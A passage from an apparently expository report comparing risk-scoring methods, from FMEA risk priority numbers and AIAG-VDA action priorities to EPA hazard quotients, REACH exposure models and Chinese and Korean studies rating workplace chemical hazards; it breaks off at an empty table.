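No 7s: 78 values  
One 7: 32 values  
Two 7s: 9 values  
Three 7s: 1 value

Most combinations of ratings have risk priority numbers (RPNs) near the bottom of the scale, and there are large gaps near the top, including one between 900 and 1,000. An RPN of 360 is higher than the RPNs of 862 combinations, though it may seem moderate on a scale that goes up to 1,000. Up to 24 combinations can share one value.

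Fifteen combinations of ratings have the product 360. One describes a dangerous failure that affects about one vehicle in three, with a moderately high chance that the manufacturer will catch it at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). Another describes a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but impossible to catch at that stage (4 × 9 × 10). Wheeler doubts that anyone would consider the two equally important.

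The effect of a one-point change in one rating depends on the other ratings. If severity and occurrence are both 1, raising detection by a point adds 1 to the RPN; if both are 10, it adds 100. The proportional effect is larger at the low end of the scale, where going from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, than at the high end, where going from 9 to 10 raises it by 11%. This matters most where customers require suppliers to act on any RPN above a threshold, a practice that Barsalou advises against. With a threshold of 100, a failure rated 7, 5 and 3 has an RPN of 105 and requires action. If another team rates detection 2 instead of 3, the RPN is 70 and no action is required.

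The three ratings supposedly have equal weight, but their influence depends on how much they vary. In a list where every severity is between 7 and 9 while detection covers the whole scale, severity can change the RPN by a factor of 1.3 and detection by a factor of 10, so the list will mostly be in order of detection. Krisper also objects that being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it any smaller. That seems too strong for a defect that an inspector would catch before the car leaves the factory, because detection then makes harm to the driver less likely.

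Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014) suggests optional weights to emphasise the scales that matter most. But doubling every severity rating doubles every RPN and leaves their order unchanged, so a user who wants severity to count for more has to raise the ratings to a power, for example by squaring them.

The Singapore formula also has weights, though they are less obvious. Doubling the hazard rating raises the score by 41%, but doubling one of the four exposure ratings raises it by only 9%, because the assessor takes a fourth root and then a square root. China's version includes more exposure factors, such as emergency measures and protective equipment. Each factor added to a geometric mean reduces the influence of the others, so a badly controlled process can get a lower risk score just because more factors are rated.

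### From the risk priority number to action priorities

The American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, used to publish separate manuals, so suppliers with customers in both countries had to prepare separate analyses. Their joint 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) lists this change among the most important in the new method.

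Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation for AIAG, gives the reasons. The RPN weights the three ratings equally, and it can't distinguish between combinations that have the same value, such as the 21 that give 80. The new table puts most weight on severity, then on occurrence, and least on detection. Barsalou compares the two methods using three failures that all have an RPN of 100. The table gives high priority to ratings of 10, 5 and 2 for severity, occurrence and detection, medium priority to 2, 10 and 5, and low priority to 5, 2 and 10.

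For failures with a severity of 9 or 10, the table as Barsalou reproduces it is:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

At a severity of 4 to 6, a failure gets a high priority only if occurrence is at least 8 and detection at least 5. For a high priority, the team must either improve the design or process or write down why the existing controls are enough. For a medium priority the team should do one of these, and for a low one it may do nothing. Barsalou stresses that the result is a priority for action, not a level of risk, so the table doesn't have to agree with any calculation of expected harm.

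The table avoids multiplication but brings back some of the problems of risk matrices. Ratings of 9, 6 and 1 (an RPN of 54) get the same high priority as three 10s (an RPN of 1,000), so a team with 40 high-priority failures has no guidance on where to start. The boundaries can also be abrupt. In the table above, a failure with a detection rating of 4 goes straight from low to high priority when its occurrence rating rises from 3 to 4, while its RPN would rise by a third.

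Other criticisms concern the table's proportions. It groups severity and occurrence into five ranges each but detection into only four, and 62 of the resulting 100 combinations have a low priority. *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System* (Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues, 2024) proposes two alternatives with the same number of categories on all three scales, though this symmetry doesn't necessarily help a table pick out the right failures.

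Quality Digest (2020) notes that the old method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. That rule was arguably stricter for very rare catastrophes, because the new table gives a low priority to a failure that could kill someone if its occurrence rating is 1, even if nobody could detect it.

Wheeler's alternative, proposed eight years before the handbook, is to rate each failure from 1 to 5 on each scale and write the ratings side by side as a three-digit code. Sorting the codes ranks failures by severity, then occurrence, then detection. Each of the 125 combinations has its own code, so different combinations never tie, and relabelling the categories in the same order can't change the ranking. The drawback is that a difference in severity always outweighs the other two ratings. A failure coded 511, as rare and as easy to catch as the scales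 allow, ranks above one coded 455.

### The two rules on the same failures

Barsalou compared the RPN and the action priority on 10,000 simulated failures, with each rating from 1 to 10 equally common. The RPN was 100 or more for 5,141 of them. The action priority was high for 3,199 and high or medium for just over 5,250, so a company that acted on both levels would address about as many failures as one that acted on RPNs of 100 or more. A company that acted only on high priorities would address 38% fewer, but it would skip failures for which the handbook recommends a response.

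The two rules gave different results for about 9% of the simulated failures. In 625 cases the priority was low although the RPN was at least 100, and in 249 it was high although the RPN was below 100. Both rules used the same ratings, so differences in judgement did not cause this. The percentage could differ in a real factory, because real ratings aren't evenly spread and Barsalou chose the threshold of 100 only to make the comparison possible.

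Petrescu, Petrescu and Constantinescu (2026) studied more realistic failures in *From Failure Analysis to Manufacturing-Informed Reliability*. They rated 12 failures of brake-by-wire systems, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical link from the pedal, and applied both rules to the same ratings. Their main example of a disagreement is FM8, a failure with the maximum severity and a modest RPN, to which they give a high action priority. FM11 has the highest RPN of the failures they discuss but a lower action priority than FM8.

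Checking their ratings against the table in Barsalou's paper gives a different picture:

| Failure | Severity, occurrence, detection | RPN | Priority in the study | Priority from Barsalou's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM11 | 6, 5, 5 | 150 | Below high | Low |
| FM10 | 9, 4, 4 | 144 | High | High |
| FM9 | 7, 5, 4 | 140 | Below high | Medium |
| FM3 | 10, 3, 4 | 120 | High | Low |
| FM4 | 9, 4, 3 | 108 | High | High |
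| FM8 | 10, 2, 3 | 60 | High | Low |

Unless the researchers used another version of the table, FM3 and FM8 should have low priorities. FM8 is then a low priority under both rules, so the study loses its main example. The broader claim that the new method ensures that teams always give priority to high-severity failures no longer holds either. The two rules still disagree about FM11, and they now disagree about FM3 as well. The disagreement about FM3 runs opposite to the researchers' argument, because its RPN is above their threshold of 100 but the table doesn't require any action.

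The results also call for caution because the researchers had neither the full team of specialists that the handbook requires nor any manufacturer's field data, and they describe FM9 as an overheating actuator in one place and a coordination error in another. The exercise does show that mistakes can happen with a lookup table too. A wrong cell is harder to spot than a multiplication error because it looks like any other cell.

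In *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) also argue that action priorities make decisions clearer and more consistent. Their pilot system for a laser-cutting process uses ratings that experts fixed in advance, and sends only medium and high risks to a language model for further analysis. They aimed to produce the reports faster and didn't test whether the new priorities are better than the old ones.

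### The case for indices

Companies still use indices despite these problems because an FMEA can run to hundreds of lines, and a team can't choose which ten to work on this month from three tiers alone. Even 120 unevenly spaced values break more ties than three priorities do. The American engineering standard SAE J1739 has allowed either method since 2021.

An index also takes little effort. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* considers the RPN seriously flawed but accepts that it is well documented and easy to apply. It requires no measurements, which is useful before production starts, when there may be nothing to measure. Wheeler says he never uses FMEA himself, but he thinks doing one at that stage can reveal overlooked problems and "beats the alternative of doing nothing".

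The record on an FMEA form may be more valuable than the score. The form lists the cause, the effect, the existing controls and all three ratings, along with who has to fix the problem and by when. The team has this information even if it never multiplies the ratings. A colleague who doubts a detection rating of 3 can ask which inspection it relies on, but would have much less to question in a bare "medium".

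The strongest evidence in favour of scoring comes from outside engineering. Hubbard considers most scoring methods "borderline or worthless", but makes an exception for simple additive models like those the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied. As eight2late explains, Dawes presented evidence that such models produce better clinical judgements than clinicians' intuition does, even when the weights come from intuition. People are good at picking out the factors that matter but worse at combining them. Researchers could check these models' predictions against what happened to the patients, an advantage that most hazard indices lack.

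## Quantitative exposure models

A quantitative model doesn't require anyone to decide how much one point is worth, but the assessor needs an estimate of exposure and a value to compare it with. EPA's inhalation method provides both if the assessor knows the concentration in the air. Where nobody has measured that concentration, European companies mostly use models that predict it from a description of the job.

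### EPA's equations

The method in EPA's guidance starts by averaging the exposure over time:

Exposure concentration = air concentration × hours per day × days per year × years ÷ averaging time

The averaging time, in hours, depends on the type of harm. For cancer it is a whole lifetime, so every extra year in the job raises the result. For other effects it is only the period of exposure, so the years cancel out and ten years in a job give the same result as twenty.

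The assessor puts the result into one of two formulas:

Hazard quotient = exposure concentration ÷ reference concentration  
Cancer risk = exposure concentration × unit risk

The unit risk is an upper estimate of the extra lifetime cancer risk from continuously breathing air that contains 1 microgram of the substance per cubic metre (µg/m³).

Suppose a worker breathes an invented solvent at 1,000 µg/m³ for 8 hours a day, 219 days a year, over 35 years. The solvent has a reference concentration of 100 µg/m³ and a unit risk of one in a million, and a lifetime is 70 years:

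Share of the year spent in this air: (8 × 219) ÷ (24 × 365) = 0.2  
Exposure concentration during the job: 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 µg/m³  
Hazard quotient: 200 ÷ 100 = 2  
Exposure concentration over a lifetime: 200 × 35 ÷ 70 = 100 µg/m³  
Cancer risk: 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The American toxic substances agency ATSDR averages cancer exposures over 78 years, which would make this risk about a tenth lower.

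EPA also solves the equations for the air concentration at which the quotient reaches 1. For xylene and the furniture painter's working hours, that concentration is 0.44 mg/m³. Even the lowest reading at the brushing positions gives a quotient of nearly 4, so all 20 positions belong in the top level of the scale that Xu and colleagues used.

A long-term average can hide dangerous peaks. If someone breathes a high concentration for four hours and then none for several days, the average may look harmless even though the peak was high enough to cause immediate effects. EPA therefore recommends assessing each period of high exposure separately, against a reference value for short exposures. It classifies an exposure as acute if it lasts up to 24 hours and as chronic if it lasts more than about a tenth of a lifetime. The number of years in a job still affects the hazard quotient because it determines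 which reference value applies.

### How EPA derives a reference concentration

EPA's toxicologists review the studies of a substance, choose the most sensitive relevant effect, and look for a concentration at which a study found no harm. Most of the studies are on animals that breathe the substance for only part of the day. Suppose rats showed no harm at 168 mg/m³ for six hours a day, five days a week:

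Equivalent continuous concentration: 168 × 6/24 × 5/7 = 30 mg/m³  
Converted from rats to humans, with a factor of 1: 30 × 1 = 30 mg/m³  
Divided by uncertainty factors of 10, 10 and 3: 30 ÷ 300 = 0.1 mg/m³

Converting to continuous exposure assumes that harm depends on concentration multiplied by time, so that six hours at 40 parts per million are as harmful as 24 hours at 10. For a substance whose effects depend on concentration alone, this makes the reference concentration stricter than necessary. The conversion from rats to humans accounts for differences such as breathing rate, airway surface area and how readily the gas dissolves in blood. Toxicologists choose the uncertainty factors, which allow for unknowns such as differences between people.

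A hazard quotient of 10 means ten times as much exposure as a quotient of 1, but not ten times as much harm. For the substance in the example, a quotient of 10 corresponds to 1 mg/m³, a thirtieth of the adjusted concentration that did the rats no harm. If another substance had good human data and a total uncertainty factor of 3, a quotient of 10 would be more than three times the level at which people showed no effect. The second case is more worrying, even though the quotients are the same. The first may still be unsafe, because people may be more sensitive than rats. The quotient also leaves out how steeply harm increases with exposure, and whether the harm is a headache or permanent nerve damage.

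EPA's cancer formula makes estimated risk proportional to exposure because, by default, the agency draws a straight line from a starting point in the data down to zero. EPA chose the straight line to be protective. If the starting point is a 10% cancer risk at 100,000 µg/m³, the unit risk is 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million per µg/m³. The line may not hold above the starting point, and EPA tells assessors not to use the unit risk there. In practice, the limit for using it is often near a risk of 1 in 100.

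### Predicting exposure from a description of the job

REACH, the European Union's regulation on registering chemicals, has created a large demand for exposure estimates. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must assess its safety, and if the substance is classified as hazardous, the company must assess exposure in every identified use. *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments* (Schlueter and Tischer, 2020) reports that European and German authorities agreed in 2014 that nearly all the estimates in registration files came from generic models, especially ECETOC TRA.

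The official guidance recommends starting with a simple model that is meant to overestimate exposure. If the estimate is above the limit for the substance, the company can improve its controls, use a more detailed model or measure the air.

ECETOC TRA, from an industry research centre, is one of the simple models. The user picks a process category from a list, such as mixing in batches or applying a product with a roller. Other choices include whether the setting is industrial or professional, how volatile the liquid is, whether there is local exhaust ventilation and how long the task lasts. The model turns these choices into a starting concentration and multipliers. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

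Starting concentration: 100 ppm  
With local exhaust ventilation: 100 × 0.1 = 10 ppm  
For a task of a few hours: 10 × 0.6 = 6 ppm

The process category affects the exposure estimate most. Spinazzè, Borghi and colleagues (2019), in *How to Obtain a Reliable Estimate of Occupational Exposure?*, describe a sensitivity analysis in which it accounted for 30% of the influence on results for liquids and 24% for solids. Two users who choose different categories for the same job may get very different estimates.

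Stoffenmanager, a Dutch web tool, began as a banding scheme for small and medium-sized firms and used the hazard bands of *COSHH essentials*. It calculates an exposure score by adding contributions from sources within a metre of the worker's head, sources elsewhere in the room, and diffuse contamination. *Evaluation of Stoffenmanager and a New Exposure Model for Estimating Occupational Exposure* describes how researchers later fitted the logarithms of these scores to measured exposures. The tool can therefore convert a score into a concentration, which most indices can't do because nobody has compared their points with measurements.

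The Advanced REACH Tool (ART) is the most detailed of the three, and Spinazzè and colleagues say only experts should use it. It has multipliers for how easily the substance becomes airborne, how much the activity releases, local controls, barriers around the source or the worker, contaminated surfaces, and the spread of the substance through the room. It covers vapours, mists and dusts, but not fumes, fibres or gases. Users can add measurements, which the tool combines with its prediction.

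The multipliers can be wrong even if every user makes the right choices. Koivisto and colleagues recalculated the general ventilation multipliers in Stoffenmanager and ART and got values up to 2.8 times as high. Some of the tools' developers rejected the criticism, but Schlueter and Tischer don't think they gave enough evidence to settle the matter.

### How the estimates compare with measurements

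A good estimate can still be lower than some measurements. Version 3 of ECETOC TRA is designed to estimate the 75th percentile of exposure, so even if it worked perfectly, a quarter of measurements would exceed the estimate. For a tool designed to estimate the 90th percentile, the expected share is a tenth.

The largest test was part of the ETEAM project, which Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) sponsored. In *Validation of Lower Tier Exposure Tools Used for REACH* (2017), van Tongeren, Lamb and colleagues compared nearly 4,000 measurements from Europe and the United States with estimates from several tools, including ECETOC TRA and Stoffenmanager but not ART. The tools generally overestimated exposure, more so for powders than for volatile liquids. But they performed less well for some activities, such as pressing tablets and transferring powders at sites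 without dedicated equipment. BAuA's *Evaluation of Tier 1 Exposure Assessment Models under REACH (eteam) Project* (2015) concludes that the estimates did not always reach the 90th percentile, which the report treats as a reasonable worst case. It also concludes that Stoffenmanager was the most balanced tool for volatile liquids and powders.

The ETEAM researchers had to use measurements that others had collected for other purposes, and to guess some missing details of the jobs. ECETOC objected that some datasets were very small and that the researchers had put some jobs in the wrong process category. It therefore considered it premature to conclude that its tool underestimates exposure in some categories.

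*Evaluation of Exposure Assessment Tools under REACH* (Lee, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) avoided most of these problems by using new measurements. Investigators from the American institute NIOSH visited 18 workplaces, took 293 air samples from workers and recorded the details the tools require. They described 53 exposure situations, such as making dentures or mixing batches of paint. Six assessors who had not seen the measurements chose inputs independently, then met to agree on one set, so the results depend much less on any one person's choices.

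Only volatile liquids had enough data for a detailed analysis, with 251 samples from 42 situations. More measurements exceeded the estimates from version 3 of ECETOC TRA than those from version 2. Lee and colleagues suggest that refinements to the inputs made the newer version's estimates less cautious. Some increase in exceedances would be expected anyway, because version 2 is meant to estimate the 90th percentile and version 3 only the 75th. The German EMKG-EXPO-TOOL gave more cautious estimates than either version, partly because it treats every product as a pure substance, whereas the liquid was a mixture in 34 of the 40 situations where the assessors could use the tool.

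In the second part of their study, on Stoffenmanager and ART, Lee and colleagues suggest that ART users who want a reasonable worst case should consider the upper confidence limit of the 90th percentile instead of the percentile itself. Spinazzè and colleagues report that both tools were reasonably accurate for volatile liquids, although ART underestimated exposure in most of the tasks.

Smaller studies give widely varying results. The table combines figures from Spinazzè and colleagues' review of 45 studies and from Schlueter and Tischer:

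| Tool | Setting | Cases in which measured exposure exceeded the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ECETOC TRA | Several Swedish industries | 31% |
| ECETOC TRA | Floor coating in the Netherlands | 12 of 14 samples |
| ECETOC TRA | Manufacturing in Japan | 3 of 52 tasks |
| ECETOC TRA | Painting in Japan | 27 of 85 tasks |
| Stoffenmanager, 90th percentile | Several Swedish industries | 17% |
| Stoffenmanager, 90th percentile | Handling powders and granules | 11% |
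| Stoffenmanager, 90th percentile | Machining | 7% |
| ART, upper limit of 90th percentile | Several Swedish industries | 3% |
| ART, geometric mean | Pharmaceutical industry | 12 of 16 scenarios |

The Swedish researchers used a different percentile for each tool, so their figures don't establish that ART is ten times as reliable as ECETOC TRA. They ran ART at the most cautious setting, the upper confidence limit of the 90th percentile, and ECETOC TRA at its default. ART's 3% also represents a single situation. The figure for ECETOC TRA is still a bad sign if, as Schlueter and Tischer say, the researchers compared the estimates with the geometric means of the measurements, because a typical measurement should rarely exceed an estimate that is meant to be high.

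The size of the errors also varies. ECETOC TRA overestimated the concentration of an anaesthetic in operating rooms by a factor of about 20. In a simulated job with a spray paint containing toluene, its estimate was too high by a factor of 3.6 and ART's by a factor of 2.9. In the pharmaceutical study, ART's estimates were on average about a third too low. *Cross-validation and refinement of the Stoffenmanager* found average errors of 9% to 77% for the tool's four formulas, all in the same direction. One formula's 90th percentile was not cautious enough, so the researchers changed the method and recalibrated it with 952 measurements.

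Several studies found that all three tools overestimate low exposures and underestimate high ones. The estimates therefore differ less between jobs than the real exposures do, much as they would in a matrix with few tiers. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the highest measurements tend to come from unusually bad days, which a model of a normal day would not predict. Van Tongeren and colleagues also found that most of the tools were less cautious where their estimates were low. This matters more in practice, because a low estimate allows a company to stop the assessment without measuring anything.

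The 45 studies left the tools untested on almost half of REACH's process categories, and new versions of the tools keep appearing. The ETEAM project, for example, tested version 4.5 of Stoffenmanager, but version 8 was current by 2020. Spinazzè and colleagues still consider ART the most accurate tool overall and Stoffenmanager the most robust when details of the job are uncertain. They warn that an ECETOC TRA estimate may make an unsafe job look safe.

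### Replacing a single figure with a distribution

An assessor who is unsure about several inputs may enter a high value for each of them, which can exaggerate the result. Suppose a hazard quotient is the product of three uncertain multipliers and the best estimate is 0.3. Each multiplier has a 5% chance of being more than three times its best estimate. Using the high value for all three gives:

0.3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 8.1

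In a Monte Carlo simulation, the assessor describes each input with a distribution instead of a single number. A computer picks a random value from each distribution, calculates the quotient, and repeats this thousands of times. If the three multipliers are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed, the results are approximately:

Median: 0.3  
95th percentile: 2.0  
Share of results above 1: 15%

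Only about one result in 450 exceeds 8.1, so an assessor who enters three high values to get the 95th percentile is being far more cautious than intended. But the best estimate of 0.3 does not show that the quotient could well be above 1.

The meaning of the 15% depends on what the distributions describe. If they describe real differences between workers, about 15% of the workers have a quotient above 1. If they describe the assessor's uncertainty about a single exposure that all workers share, there is a 15% chance that every worker's quotient is above 1. An assessor who mixes the two kinds of distribution can't tell which statement is true. ART separates them by reporting a percentile for the variation in exposure and a confidence interval for the uncertainty about that percentile. In a study of benzene exposure from a metal-parts washer, adding measurements narrowed this interval.

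Simulation doesn't help if the assessor treats related inputs as independent. A rush order may require more solvent, longer hours and an open booth door all at once. If the three multipliers in the example always rise together, the 95th percentile is 8.1 after all.

Monte Carlo simulation can't supply missing knowledge. If the input distributions are guesses, more repetitions only calculate the consequences of those guesses more precisely. Choosing the wrong process category or ventilation multiplier shifts the whole output distribution without widening it, so the spread doesn't alert the user to the error.

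### Missing values, other routes and false precision

If a substance has no inhalation reference value, EPA tells assessors at contaminated sites to ask its technical support centre for a provisional one. If the centre has no suitable data, the assessors should describe the risk qualitatively and explain how the missing value affects the assessment.

Researchers sometimes calculate a missing reference concentration themselves. Xu and colleagues derived one of 3.5 mg/m³ for ethyl acetate from a reference dose, a type of limit that EPA normally sets for swallowed substances, using body weight and the volume of air a person breathes in a day. EPA advises against such simple conversions without help from its specialists, because the body may handle an inhaled substance differently from a swallowed one. It mentions that the conversion might not be appropriate for irritants. The quotient for ethyl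 acetate looks just like the one for xylene, but it is based on a much less secure reference value.

Mixtures are another difficulty, since the furniture painters breathe several solvents at once. Assessors can add the solvents' hazard quotients to get a total called the hazard index. According to EPA, they should ideally add only the quotients for substances that affect the same organs, because otherwise the total is too high.

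All these calculations also leave out skin exposure, such as when a painter wipes a brush with a wet rag. ECETOC TRA has a separate module for skin exposure, but the ETEAM project didn't have enough data to validate it. The available measurements came from different methods that gave different results, and Schlueter and Tischer describe skin exposure as the biggest weakness of exposure assessment under REACH. Better ventilation could therefore lower the painter's hazard quotient without reducing exposure through the hands.

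A quotient can also look more precise than it is. EPA describes a reference concentration as an estimate "with uncertainty spanning perhaps an order of magnitude". If this range is centred on the published value, the painter's quotient of 58 could be anything from 18 to 180. The uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because the whole range is far above 1. But a quotient of 0.8 could be anything from 0.25 to 2.5, so the toxicology isn't precise enough for an assessor to treat the exposure as safe just because the quotient is below 1.

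## The same hazards rated by several methods

Comparing a hazard quotient of 58 with a "medium" on a risk matrix, or with advice to install local exhaust ventilation, requires putting the results on a common scale. Most of the researchers who have tried this are based in China. The largest comparisons come from a group at Zhejiang province's disease control centre, which published one study in 2020 and another, on different industries, in 2022.

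### Six methods in five industries

For the first study, Xu and colleagues visited 50 firms, ten each in leather, wooden furniture, textile printing and dyeing, paper printing, and garments. All but five were small or micro firms. The team identified 809 cases, each a hazard at a particular work position. Furniture accounts for 470 of the cases and garments for 14.

The researchers rated the cases with EPA's inhalation method, Singapore's index, *COSHH essentials* and three methods that use tiers. The tiered method from the University of Queensland in Australia combines exposure, likelihood and consequences on a diagram. The Romanian one is a matrix of severity and probability with seven risk levels. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) publishes the third, a set of matrices that combine the health hazard with the probability or level of exposure.

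To compare the results, the team divided each risk level by the highest level of the method and called the answer a risk ratio. Level 2 out of 5, for example, gives 0.4. EPA's method and *COSHH essentials* don't produce risk levels, so the researchers assigned them:

| Level | EPA hazard quotient | *COSHH essentials* control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1 | None |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | General ventilation |
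| 3 | 0.5 to 1 | Engineering control |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | Containment |
| 5 | 2 or more | Expert advice |

Dividing the levels treats ranks as quantities, and the lowest possible ratio depends on the method. It is 0.14 on the Romanian scale, 0.2 on the five-level scales and 0.4 for *COSHH essentials*, where even general ventilation counts as level 2. A job with the lowest possible rating under every method would therefore seem almost three times as risky under *COSHH essentials* as under the Romanian matrix.

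The median risk ratios were:

| Method | Leather | Furniture | Textile printing | Paper printing | Garments | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
| *COSHH essentials* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Singapore | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Australian | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Romanian | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
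| ICMM | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The order in the last column partly reflects the conversion. It is also based on different sets of cases, because EPA has no reference concentrations for the dusts in garment factories, so its method couldn't rate them.

The methods agreed better on the order of the cases than on their level. Xu and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two methods put the cases in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Correlations between pairs of the five methods other than EPA's ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. EPA's correlations with those five ranged from −0.26 to 0.23. One likely reason is that EPA's method put every leather case it could rate in level 5, so it gave no order within that industry.

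The researchers also checked which methods were right by comparing the ratings with a Chinese government catalogue, in which leading experts had classed the risk as severe in leather and furniture, medium in the two kinds of printing, and low in garments. They concluded that the EPA, Singapore and COSHH ratings followed this order and that the other three methods couldn't distinguish between the industries.

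That verdict seems too harsh on the ICMM matrices. Their medians also fall in the official order, and by the study's significance tests they missed only one required difference, between paper printing and garments. EPA's method passed without being tested on garments. The catalogue is also a weak standard, because it classes whole industries rather than the ten firms the team visited in each, and it consists of expert judgements. Xu and colleagues cite a second ranking that agrees with it, in which the province placed leather 11th of 31 manufacturing sectors, furniture 12th and garments 26th. But that ranking combined disease surveillance with risk assessment, so it isn't independent evidence either.

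### One spray painter, three ratings

The xylene readings are a good place to look for the cause of a disagreement, because the study gives the air concentration. At 42 spray-painting positions in the furniture factories, the mean was 24.55 mg/m³. Suppose a painter works in this air for eight hours a day on 250 days a year. China's occupational limit for xylene is 50 mg/m³, and the example assumes a Singapore hazard rating of 2:

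EPA exposure concentration: 24.55 × 8/24 × 250/365 = 5.6 mg/m³  
EPA hazard quotient: 5.6 ÷ 0.1 = 56, which is level 5 (risk ratio 1.0)

Singapore exposure ratio: 24.55 ÷ 50 = 0.49, which is an exposure rating of 2  
Singapore risk: √(2 × 2) = 2, which is level 2 (risk ratio 0.4)

A hazard rating of 3 would give 2.4, which also rounds to level 2. If the painter uses the paint by the litre, *COSHH essentials* recommends engineering control, which is level 3 (0.6) in the conversion table.

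Both calculations use the same air measurement, so the gap between level 5 and level 2 can't come from a disagreement about exposure. Swapping the two methods' reference values shows how much of the gap comes from those values. With the occupational limit in place of EPA's reference concentration, the quotient is 0.11 and the painter drops to level 2, the same as in the Singapore method. With EPA's value in the Singapore formula, the painter's exposure is 245 times the reference value, which raises the exposure rating to 5 but the risk level only to 3 (√(2 × 5) = 3.2).

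The reference value therefore explains all three levels of the gap in one direction and only one level in the other. The Singapore formula limits the effect of exposure, so a substance with a hazard rating of 2 can't go above level 3, however much of it is in the air.

As another test of accuracy, Xu and colleagues compared the ratings for xylene and ethyl acetate at the painting positions. They considered xylene the greater risk because it had a lower reference concentration and was present at a larger fraction of its occupational limit. Only the EPA and Singapore ratings were significantly higher for xylene. But the EPA method uses that reference concentration and the Singapore method uses that fraction, so the test favoured both methods. *COSHH essentials* was unlikely to distinguish the solvents, since they are similarly volatile and the team couldn't establish accurately how much of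 each the painters used.

### Five other industries

In 2022, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 151 firms, with 1,519 cases from sand mining, iron and steel casting, ship repair, equipment repair and petrol stations. EPA's method again gave the highest median, 1.0. The ICMM matrices, which had the lowest median in the first study, had a median of 0.8 in this one, the same as *COSHH essentials*.

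The methods that followed the official order of the industries changed too:

| Method | 2020 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Yes, without garments | Rated only two industries |
| *COSHH essentials* | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Australian | No | Yes |
| Romanian | No | Yes |
| ICMM | No | Yes |

The researchers had attributed the failures of the Australian, Romanian and ICMM methods in the first study to their reliance on the assessor's experience. But all three methods passed in the second study, where they relied on it just as much. Differences between the industries, or in who did the rating, may matter more than any fixed property of the methods.

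*COSHH essentials* failed because it put every petrol station case in the top level, although the catalogue classes petrol stations as low risk. Petrol vapour averaged 4% of the occupational limit while staff filled cars and under 1% while tankers unloaded. The scheme doesn't use air measurements, and for petrol it told users to seek expert advice. The conversion table counts this advice from HSE as level 5, although the advice isn't a finding that the risk is very high.

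EPA's method could rate only ship repair and equipment repair, which the catalogue puts in the same class, so the method could not be tested on the order of industries. The two industries do show that converting hazard quotients to levels can hide large differences. Xylene averaged 1.15 times the occupational limit where workers sprayed ships and 0.047 times where they sprayed equipment. For someone working eight hours a day on 250 days a year, those exposures give hazard quotients of about 131 and 5, which both convert to level 5.

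The 2022 study also rated four individual substances. EPA's method put xylene (median 1.0) above benzene (0.4), while Singapore's put benzene (0.4) above xylene (0.2). EPA's hazard quotient leaves out cancer, the best-known danger of benzene, while Singapore's hazard rating includes it. By the researchers' own standard, benzene should have scored about the same as xylene or slightly higher. They still judged EPA's method the most accurate because it detected a difference between the two solvents that their statistical test of the exposures had missed. Detecting that difference is of little use, since the method may have ranked the two solvents in the wrong order.

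### 36 substances in South Korea

*Comparison of the Qualitative and the Quantitative Risk Assessment of Hazardous Substances* (Moon, Han and colleagues, 2021) applied two methods to the same concentrations, taken from Korean national workplace measurements for 36 substances. Any disagreement between the methods therefore could not come from differences in the concentration data.

The first was CHARM, which Korea's occupational safety agency developed from British control banding. It multiplies an exposure level by a hazard level, each from 1 to 4. All 36 substances were known or suspected to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, so each had a hazard level of 4. For 35 of them the concentration was below a tenth of the occupational limit, which is exposure level 1:

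Risk = 1 × 4 = 4, or "moderate"

Vanadium pentoxide was slightly above a tenth of its limit and got 2 × 4 = 8, or "high".

The second method was a quantitative assessment that used hazard quotients and, for some carcinogens, an estimated cancer risk. With a cautious estimate of exposure, it put 17 substances in the low tier, 8 in moderate, 4 in high and 7 in very high. The two methods gave the same tier for only 8 of the 36 substances. The quantitative tier was lower for 17 and higher for 11.

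The results for n-hexane and 2-methoxyethyl acetate show why. Their concentrations were 1.7% and 2.0% of their occupational limits, and CHARM rated both moderate, but the hazard quotient was below 0.1 for n-hexane and above 1 for 2-methoxyethyl acetate. Since the percentages are so close, the occupational limit and the health-based reference value must be very far apart for at least one of the two.

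Moon and colleagues concluded that neither method's results can be used to predict the other's. That is clearly true for this list of substances, but the list made agreement unlikely. With the hazard level fixed at 4 and nearly every exposure level at 1, CHARM could barely distinguish the substances, and the researchers want the comparison repeated with less toxic ones. They also chose the four quantitative tiers for this study. Korea's official guideline has a single cut-off, at a quotient of 1 or a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, which would have put 29 substances on one side and 7 on the other.

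### Silica dust in foundries

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application and comparison of five risk assessment methods*, went one step further and held the occupational limit constant as well. They studied 67 posts in 25 Chinese foundries where workers breathed more silica dust than the limit of 0.3 mg/m³ allows. Silica dust scars the lungs. All five methods started from the same measurements and the same limit, and they still gave different results:

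| Method | Mild | Moderate | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
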